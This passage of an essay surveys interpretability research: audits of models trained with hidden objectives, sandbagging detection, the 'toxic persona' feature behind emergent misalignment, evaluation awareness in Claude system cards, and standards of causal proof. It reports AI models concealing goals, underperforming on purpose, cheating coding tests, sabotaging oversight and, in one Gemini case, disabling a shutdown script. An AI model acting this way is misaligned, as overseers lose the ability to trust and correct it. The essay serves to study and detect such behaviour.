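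Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it made the underlying problems no easier. He is not hostile to the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for a meeting that Goodfire had helped to organise, he said that the number of success stories was rising fast. "A hunch" fairly described much of the essay in October, but it fits less well after the November papers, which contain measurements on several models. His objection about the underlying problems is harder to answer, and a similar point is behind Jacob Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton also wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

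Cammarata has accepted part of this criticism. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news was not a full solution, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Hilton's figure is a judgement about how well people understand what the parts of a network do together, whereas Cammarata's percentage counts the parts that have a label. As an estimate of how much of the computation anyone can explain, Hilton's figure is at least possible, although nobody has defined a unit in which to check it. It would be wrong as a share of neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, 0.01% of which is 130, and researchers have reasonable descriptions of far more neurons than that in models of this size.

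Two groups correctly described the neurons of the small network that combined reorderings of five items, but not how those neurons combine, according to the study that tried to turn their accounts into proofs. Neither account gave a useful guarantee of the network's accuracy, even though it had only one hidden layer. Researchers therefore understood nearly all of the network judged by the number of labeled neurons, but none of it judged by the accuracy they could prove.

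The gap is much wider in a language model. With 1.3 million neurons, there are more than 800 billion pairs that might affect each other, not counting the attention heads that carry information between tokens. Most of these connections probably do nothing useful on any given prompt. Labels help researchers guess which ones matter, and good labels would make an attribution graph much easier to read, but researchers still have to confirm each guess with an intervention. Shone and Dunlap's result on facts has the same gap. They could interpret the neurons involved in a fact one by one, but had to change many of them together to make the model get the fact wrong.

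The labels still matter. If neurons are readable, researchers can study a model without first training an SAE on it, which also avoids the SAE's errors. Labels may also be useful long before anyone can explain the whole computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on examples.

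## Prediction and practical use as tests of understanding

Researchers can check whether a neuron helps detect harmful text without agreeing on what neurons represent. Some would judge all of interpretability this way, and accept an explanation of a model when it lets someone predict or do something they couldn't before. It is therefore important to know how well the same person could have done without looking inside the model.

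### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic turned this idea into a game. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which are the networks that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective.

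The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke the behaviour, so the results don't show how much examining the model's internals helped compared with reading its training data.

*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a follow-up on an open copy of the model, shows that internal evidence can depend heavily on which text is analyzed. The features distinguished concealment from confession only when the analysis covered the model's own replies, and the difference disappeared when the analysis averaged over whole conversations. Some of the features came from the deceptive training, while others were ordinary language patterns that the training had strengthened.

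Another 2025 game used models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, a behavior called sandbagging. Prompting alone was not enough to identify them. Britain's AI Security Institute found that probes and sparse autoencoders helped but were fragile and prone to error. Further training on the test tasks worked well for eliminating sandbagging but less well for detecting it.

Games with human teams are hard to draw statistical conclusions from, because each one takes skilled people days and nobody can replay a game after hearing the answer.

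### Fifty-six models to investigate

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which they could restart from scratch as often as they liked. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

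The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool. These are some of the averages:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text | About 35% |
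| The same, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked without using the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

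Some failures came more from the agent than from the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering did more harm, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent spent its effort on those.

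Interpretability did help in some cases. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it to AI policy. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with the text completions written by the helper.

A stronger agent might get more out of the same features, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between good evidence and successful audits to narrow as agents improve. But the benchmark also favoured interpretability, because the researchers had planted each behaviour with brief, narrow training, which tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. Faults that emerge gradually in ordinary training may be harder to identify from activations.

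A more recent result points the other way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Agents with access to these descriptions beat the baselines on an auditing benchmark. Training rewards the first model for including real information that the second can use to rebuild the activation, an incentive that earlier methods of this kind often lacked. This doesn't guarantee that every statement in a description is true, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a model that verbalises activations can invent the thoughts someone wants to monitor.

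### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Explaining a fault that nobody intended is a harder test than finding one that someone planted for an audit. Researchers discovered in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Other bad training data also causes it. When a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

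Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. They worked at OpenAI, which had made GPT-4o, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They ran the original and the retrained models on the same 44 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare them. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
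2. They steered the original model with each of these features and selected the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers while leaving the text coherent. Steering the retrained models in the opposite direction made them behave better.
3. They read the texts that activated the ten features most.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. This suggests that the model learned many kinds of character from its original training text, including some who give bad advice. Strengthening such a character would be an easy way to fit new data containing bad advice about cars, but it would also make bad advice on other subjects more likely, such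 as advice to rob a bank.

The researchers then checked whether the feature could signal misalignment before ordinary tests did. They trained models on 6,000 examples each, varying the share of bad ones. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, though the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when the share reached 25% for subtly wrong health advice and 75% for insecure code.

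Whether this counts as predicting misbehaviour depends on what one wants to predict. Each mixture was used in a separate training run, so the models with 5% bad data did not go on to misbehave. The feature indicated what a larger share of bad data would do. That helps a developer decide whether to keep using a data source, but a developer who wanted to know whether a finished model was safe might call it a false alarm.

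Another case is closer to a real prediction. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active. On broader tests, the model was indeed more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this audit was fairly easy, since they already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that produced it. When they repeated the first step without those prompts, comparing activations only on the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they could not do the second step, which tests whether a feature matters, without knowing what misbehaviour to look for.

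A simpler method might have suggested the same explanation. When the researchers produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, some of that reasoning mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Anyone who read it could have guessed that the model was playing a character. The sparse autoencoder was still useful for GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, and it gave the researchers a direction they could test by steering.

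### Neurons as ready-made tools

Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their labels. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they steered a model about as well as trained methods. Researchers can steer with a neuron without any training by adding its output vector. A detector has to distinguish many similar cases, which labelled examples help it do, whereas steering needs only a push in roughly the right direction.

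Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of their test models had backdoors that made them misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger. This approach and the search for persona features both needed the model from before the change. The tools in "AuditBench" used only the altered model, which may partly explain why they did so poorly.

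Their most practical finding concerns unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They studied public models that were supposed to have forgotten material about cyberattacks, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Other researchers can check this without accepting their other claims about neurons, because the right intervention should bring the knowledge back only if it was hidden rather than deleted.

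### Interpretability in assessments before release

AI companies publish a report called a system card with each major model, and some of these reports now include evidence from the model's internals. The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model was also very good at recognising tests. When a team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This would have been hard to find with ordinary testing, because it is hard to write a test that a capable model can't recognise.

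The 8% is hard to interpret because several other steering vectors also stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, without leading it to blackmail. As in the J-lens experiment on blackmail, the edit may have disturbed something besides the model's suspicion.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema also criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair,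 because the Mythos score relies on a judge's reading of how an internal state relates to a choice, whereas the Sonnet experiment changed the awareness and measured the result.

Much routine interpretability work starts from behaviour. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson) reports that Anthropic's researchers typically find a worrying transcript first, then look for the features that were active in it, and may use those features to monitor other transcripts. Behaviour has also weighed heavily in Anthropic's assessment of overall risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it more uncertain. Interpretability adds evidence about why a model behaves well or badly on tests, but these examples don't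 establish that a model has no dangerous objective.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also use a model's internals to learn about the subject the model has mastered. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that human players lack.

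They represented each concept as a vector v in one layer and solved

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, subject to constraints that define the concept.

The method pushes most entries of the concept vector to zero, as in a sparse autoencoder, which keeps the concept simple. For a plan that spans several moves, the constraints require the vector to separate the line of play that AlphaZero preferred from lines it considered and rejected.

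Many such vectors would represent ideas that every strong player knows, or nothing in particular. The researchers therefore kept only concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and that were teachable, meaning that another AI with no prior knowledge of them could learn to use them. They turned these concepts into chess puzzles. In one, most players would take a pawn on the more active side of the board, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side.

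Four of the world's top chess grandmasters tried a set of puzzles and then studied AlphaZero's moves. Afterward, all four were better at finding the moves that AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves. This evidence is unusual because the learners were experts in a game that people have studied for centuries.

The players' improvement is weaker evidence that the vectors were responsible, because the study compared only four players, each with their own earlier performance. A grandmaster might also improve after an hour studying any selection of AlphaZero's surprising moves. A second group could test this by studying positions chosen without the vectors.

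In 2026, researchers who had examined a model trained to detect Alzheimer's disease reported a new class of biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease. Doctors can test this claim on new patients without using the model. If the biomarkers hold up, the discovery will matter much more than most results in interpretability, but it still won't settle whether the researchers understood the model.

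### Useful explanations can be false

An explanation of a model can be useful and still be wrong. For example, researchers might conclude that a model detects a disease from substance A in the blood when it really uses substance B. If the two usually rise together, a blood test for A would work despite the mistake. Edits to stored facts had a similar problem, because they also worked in layers where causal tracing found little sign of the fact.

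Practical use isn't necessary for understanding. The account of how a transformer adds numbers modulo 113 is among the best-supported explanations of any network, even though there is no practical need to use a transformer for addition. A tool can also be useful without an explanation. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use probes as the first stage in detecting jailbreaks, because probes cost far less to run than a separate language model. The probes' value depends on how many jailbreaks they catch, whether or not anyone knows what they respond to.

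A practical success still counts for something, and Bayes' rule says how much:

odds after the success = odds before × P(success if the explanation is true) / P(success if it is false).

Suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being true, and people using it would succeed 90% of the time if it is true. If they would have succeeded 80% of the time even if it were false, a success raises its probability only to 53%. If they would have succeeded only 10% of the time, a success raises it to 90%. Haiku's failure on the string "@@" is closer to the second case, since few people would have expected it without knowing about the counting heads.

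A baseline estimates the second probability, so a weak baseline makes an explanation look better than it is. In "AuditBench", the internal tools did reasonably well compared with chat on the easiest group of models, but text completion with a helper model succeeded in 86.6% of runs there. Someone who had worked only on improving the internal tools would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* raised a more general form of this worry earlier, arguing that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, it is probably better to do without it. That goes too far if it means that studying internals never helps, given what steering revealed about Sonnet 4.5. But it is a reasonable default assumption that each new result has to overcome.

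### The pragmatic programme

Smith, Nanda and others at Google DeepMind built their research programme around such comparisons. In "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", they recommend choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a problem with future ones, and trying the simplest methods first. They regret spending much of 2024 on improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, because nobody knew how useful a given reduction in error was. They think they learned little from six months of this work about whether the method would do what they had hoped, and far more once they tested it on practical tasks.

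One of the team's own investigations, which didn't require looking at activations, shows why they start with simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that what looked like self-preservation was confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

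The programme leaves more room for understanding than its name suggests, because a proxy task can be a prediction that would be false if the explanation were wrong. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, then removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. The authors also warn that a good score on a task can mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

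"The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap" objects that this way of working selects methods that improve a metric instead of methods that explain the network. The objection has some merit when a team keeps adjusting a method until it passes, but less when the team makes its predictions before the experiment, because a wrong explanation would usually predict the wrong result.

### The case for full understanding anyway

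Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the older goal of understanding networks completely. Gao compares practical methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the resulting picture can be badly wrong. A debugger, which displays the whole state of the program, often exposes several false assumptions at once. Gao also argues that a fix may stop working without warning on a new kind of model if nobody knows why it works, whereas someone who does know has a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

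Gao thinks this goal is specific enough to measure. Researchers can replace activations with values simulated from an explanation and check whether the model still works, as Goodfire later did for individual neurons. They can also apply causal scrubbing to a whole circuit. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them harder over time.

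Gao's evidence of progress is a set of language models that his team trained to have very few connections. Some of their behaviours need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while the name-tracking circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads with 64 channels each. But the team's models were new and built to be easier to understand. Gao guesses that the approach will extend to existing models, which matters most because those are the ones people use.

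An earlier dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, illustrates why an explanation may have to be nearly complete. Suppose a model that predicts words only from their overall frequency has a loss of 7, a mediocre language model has 2.1 and an excellent one has 2.0. The mediocre model achieves 98% of the excellent model's improvement over the frequency-based model. An explanation that recovers 98% of that improvement might therefore cover only what the mediocre model can also do, and leave out whatever makes the excellent one dangerous. One participant estimated that explanations of large models would need to recover about 99%. Another replied that the important differences may lie in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly.

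That reply favours the pragmatic programme, and so does a comment on Gao's post. The commenter argues that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that nobody could answer even one question about it with certainty, because structure elsewhere in the model might invalidate the answer. Backup heads are a small example of such structure. Potts is more optimistic, pointing out that biologists try to understand systems that nobody designed and that are much harder to observe.

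The best argument for continuing the ambitious work is that a deeper understanding of what causes misbehavior would help developers correct it at its source and tell whether a fix has worked. Suppose a company monitors the toxic persona feature and changes the model's training until the feature stays inactive. The model may now behave better, or it may misbehave in a way that this feature doesn't register. Another commenter on Gao's post argues that every practical method of this kind has a limit, because using the signal creates pressure to evade it.

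## Audits of published claims and proposed standards of proof

In 2026, two groups of researchers audited published interpretability papers, and both concluded that such papers often make stronger causal claims than their experiments support. Neither audit is precise enough to establish how often this happens, but each identifies habits that several proposed standards of proof are meant to correct.

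### Assumptions that papers leave out

A patching experiment shows what changed when the researchers intervened. To conclude that the patched component is part of the mechanism, they need further assumptions, such as that the patch did not activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Economists call these identification assumptions and usually state them near the start of an econometrics paper.

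Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. The ten included the studies of name tracking in GPT-2 small and of dictionary features in Claude 3 Sonnet. None had a section listing its assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Lin and Liu judged that five papers used a score such as faithfulness in place of an argument about their assumptions. Only two papers clearly distinguished scores from assumptions, and both were mainly about how such scores can mislead.

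Some of these judgements are debatable. One person did the coding, and the name-tracking study got the lowest mark for falsifiability even though Wang and colleagues had run a strict completeness test on their circuit and reported that the circuit failed.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again neither found a section on assumptions. However, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they would have missed a section in the main text. They also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers offered a score in place of an argument. On the stricter count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense because researchers who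 use patching had already published a lot about how it can fail.

Lin and Liu want each paper's abstract to state whether its claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. They want the main text to number the assumptions, give a test of each or a finding that would contradict it, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. They acknowledge that this could turn into boilerplate. It would still take little effort, and it would have prompted researchers to ask about dormant pathways before someone found one in GPT-2.

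### Claims on Pearl's three levels

The other audit compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, used a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts causal questions by the evidence they need. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
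|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | One can decode refusal from this layer |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| 3. Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, would a different activation have made the model refuse? | The change would have caused refusal on this prompt |

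Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. The third level is especially hard to reach in medicine, because a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. It is easier to reach in interpretability, because a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt and change one activation the second time, though they still have to decide what else to hold fixed. Many of the claims that Joshi and colleagues put on this level are still hard to establish, because calling something "the circuit" for a behaviour suggests that there is no other, and rerunning one circuit can't show that.

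One audit covered 186 claims from 50 papers and gave each claim one level for its method and another for its wording. If researchers train a probe (level 1) and write that the model "encodes" nationality (level 3), the gap is two levels. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% went beyond their method, 76 by one level and 23 by two. The average share of such claims was higher in papers on circuit discovery (64%) than in applied work (35%). Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the problem.

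Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and coded the claims under human oversight, and seven models, including Opus, then coded them again from a fixed prompt. The share of claims coded as having a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Opus found a gap in 42% of claims in this second round, well below its earlier figure. All seven models agreed on the level of a claim's wording in about a third of cases.

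The result also depends on what researchers mean by a few common words. The audit's codebook puts "encodes" on level 3, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on level 1. A probing paper that uses the word would therefore have the largest possible gap in the audit and still pass the checklist. The codebook also ignores hedges, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". Excluding gaps that came only from conventional verbs or the word "the" lowered the share to 47%.

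As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, their audit is better evidence about how readers could misunderstand papers than about how many findings are wrong. For example, one paper in their sample described its work as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. This claimed more than its methods supported, but several groups have since replicated its findings.

### One claim under five standards

Suppose researchers find that the activation of a component in the middle of a language model predicts the nationality of the person a sentence is about. When they replace the component's activation on a sentence about Monet with its activation on a sentence about Verdi, the model says that Monet's native language was Italian. They conclude that the component represents the person's nationality.

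*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a meaning to a component merely because it matters for behaviour, a probe can read it, and restoring it after ablation undoes the damage. Researchers have proposed several standards for what further evidence to require.

Lee and colleagues want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The nationality claim is falsifiable if some result would count against it, such as the swap changing answers about language but not about citizenship. To be reproducible in their sense, it must hold on text unlike the original data. They imagine a translation model whose training text mentions no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish could be detecting doctors or men, and researchers can't tell which from the training text. If it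 detects doctors, the model is choosing gender by profession, which may be an unwanted bias. Similarly, most French people in a dataset probably speak French and have French names, so the researchers would need to test cases such as French-speaking Belgians. They could use a predictive claim to anticipate where the model is likely to fail, perhaps on people who changed nationality.

Lee and colleagues also rated four families of methods, and none met all three criteria:

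| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which decide by way of concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These judgements are about methods in general, so they don't establish whether a particular claim is sound. A probe for nationality might work on every dataset without showing whether the model uses that information.

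Eftekharizadeh would compare the swap with a control that removes the link to nationality and otherwise matches the swap as closely as possible. A perfect match isn't achievable, so researchers should also measure and report the differences that remain. The researchers could shuffle the nationalities among the people in their data, fit a direction to the shuffled labels, and patch along it. His measure is

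specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control.

If the real direction shifts the answer by 10 units and the shuffled one by 7, the specificity is 3, and the control reproduces 70% of the effect. His rule requires the upper end of this share's 95% confidence interval to be below 50%, so the claim would fail. Researchers must also choose the layer before they see what the intervention does, analyse the final test data only once, and check that the two edits are about equally large.

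Eftekharizadeh's own experiments, on questions that came with an expert's opinion, show why such a control matters. When he patched activations from the answering stage into a model's later explanation, they moved the output by 0.194. Activations from a prompt in which the expert favoured another option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect was unrelated to the expert's choice. He concludes from a failed control only that researchers have not established the claim, because the model might use the information somewhere they didn't look.

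*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on a long debate in the philosophy of science about how to choose between explanations that fit the same data. It defines a valid explanation of a neural network as one that is about the model itself, refers to real things inside it, gives a causal mechanism and makes claims that tests could refute. The swap alone doesn't give a causal mechanism, because it doesn't show how the component gets the nationality or what later layers do with it.

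In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the same researchers list virtues for ranking valid explanations. They consider three especially important: simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if small changes to it only lower

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data. Suppose that the nationality explanation has a log accuracy of −20 and a complexity of 10, both in bits, so it scores −30. An exception for athletes that improves the fit by 2 bits but takes 5 bits to state lowers the score to −33, so the researchers should leave it out. If limiting the claim to questions about language improves the fit by 8 bits at the same cost, the score rises to −27, and the original claim was too broad. The arithmetic is easy once the numbers exist, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody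 has settled how to measure the simplicity of an explanation in interpretability.

They judged that circuit studies do poorly at explaining many behaviours with the same parts and at deriving general laws. They considered compact proofs, which test how much of a network's accuracy an explanation can guarantee, especially promising.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out six principles, which in this case lead to the following questions:

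- **Measurement:** Would the result change if the researchers patched or scored it differently?
- **Object:** Is a single component the right unit, or do many components represent nationality together?
- **Use:** Does the model use this information when it answers?
- **Role:** Does the component work out the nationality, or only pass it on?
- **Organisation:** Which parts supply the information, which parts read it, and are there backups?
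- **Invariance:** What stays the same in other contexts and in retrained copies of the model?

Researchers may have to return to an earlier question after answering the last one. If retrained copies handle nationality the same way but in different components, the single component was the wrong thing to explain.

Hu and colleagues take these distinctions from neuroscience, which took decades to work them out. Zebra finches can't sing properly when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along, so researchers can't infer from its effect what the region itself does. Ablating part of a language model can mislead researchers in the same way. The principles help researchers choose their next experiment, but they don't set a standard for how much evidence would be enough to answer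 any of the questions.

A comment on an AI safety forum sets a far more demanding standard. It defines success for the whole field as being able to pick any part of a model at random and nearly always explain 90% of the optimisation that training applied to it. Roughly, this means that a model rebuilt from the explanations should work as well as the original would have after 90% of its training compute. The commenter thinks this would require explaining well over 99% of the improvement in loss. The explanations could be up to about a thousand times shorter than the model, but for a model with a trillion parameters they would still fill at least 200,000 pages.

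The nationality claim would barely count towards this. The researchers presumably reported the component because it was easy to interpret, and even a correct label might describe little of what it learned in training. Random selection is useful even to those who find the 90% target unrealistic, because it prevents researchers from presenting only their best cases.

### Where the standards conflict

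Under all of these proposals, neither a probe alone nor an intervention with the expected effect is enough evidence that the model uses nationality. Their other recommendations sometimes conflict.

Hu and colleagues encourage researchers to revise what they are trying to explain as evidence comes in. Eftekharizadeh warns that anyone who keeps replacing failed methods will eventually get a positive result by luck. Researchers can follow both pieces of advice by revising on one set of data and saving another for a single final test. Eftekharizadeh did this, and abandoned two methods before settling on his main one.

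The disagreement about simplicity is harder to resolve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard it as a sign that an explanation is true. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns against a bias towards elegant algorithms, since a model may learn any shortcut that gives the right answers. The name-tracking circuit supports the warning, since the simpler version without backup heads was the worse explanation. Researchers can reasonably use simplicity to choose between explanations that have passed the same intervention tests, but not as a substitute for those tests.

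Some standards also address different problems. Researchers can satisfy Joshi and colleagues without another experiment by replacing "represents nationality" with "allows a probe to predict nationality". That makes the paper more accurate but does not help explain a random part of the model. Even researchers who agree on a standard may struggle to compare results because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, they may trace the same behaviour through attention heads, learned features or neurons, and use incompatible metrics.

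### How strict to be in a young field

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic make the main case against relying on quantitative tests too early. They argue that such tests work well when a field already knows the plausible hypotheses. A physicist in the 1800s who carefully compared the known explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear fusion. Similarly, a rigorous test of whether a component tracks nationality or native language is of little use if the component tracks something nobody has thought of.

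They also worry about papers that measure a metric carefully without showing that it tracks what the researchers care about. In Anthropic's own work on dictionary learning, for example, one technique looked promising in summary scores until researchers inspected the features.

Olah and Jermyn suggest looking for structure too detailed to be noise or a product of the method. Their example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, because nobody could reasonably attribute the pattern to his microscope. Such a finding counts as evidence even if it is cherry-picked, since one clear picture of cells is enough to show that the structure exists.

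This is a good defence of exploratory work, but it gives much less support to the conclusions people draw from that work. If a model's activations for different nationalities formed a map of Europe, the pattern would probably be real, but it could still come from the model's lookup table for words, as most of the location information did in Pythia-160m. Olah and Jermyn agree that researchers have to rule out such sources, and they cite saliency maps whose structure mostly came from the input image. Ruling them out often takes the same negative controls that stricter researchers want.

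*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) distinguishes exploratory studies, which look for discoveries, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis under a detailed plan written in advance. Neither repeating an exploratory study nor adding a significance test makes it confirmatory. On this view, the swap between Monet and Verdi is a good exploratory result, but it would be a mistake to publish it as proof of what the component represents.

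The standard of proof should therefore depend more on how people will use a claim than on the age of the field. Someone who reports a curious component mainly needs to describe it accurately. A company that cites the component as evidence that a model is safe to release should have to show controls, tests on new data and the cases where the explanation failed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a less demanding standard, under which researchers state what they compared a result with, how uncertain it is and where it applies.

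Lan and colleagues propose minimal guidelines that researchers would debate and revise on a shared website. The site would also host replications and negative results that now get lost in forum threads. They answer the objection that practical success is enough by arguing that someone still has to define success and check that the benchmark resembles real use.

Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. In the study being audited, researchers patch components and measure how much the probability of "urgent" rises. Suppose it starts at 20%, with "not urgent" at 40% and irrelevant words sharing the rest. A patch that only makes the irrelevant words less likely could raise "urgent" to 29% and "not urgent" to 57%. The component would look important, but the model would still favour "not urgent" by about two to one. When the auditors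 compare the two logits instead, several supposedly important components have almost no effect, and they reject the study for clinical use. An auditor could catch this error with a one-line guideline about metrics, without first settling what counts as a good explanation. But the website depends on contributions from researchers, whom Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited.
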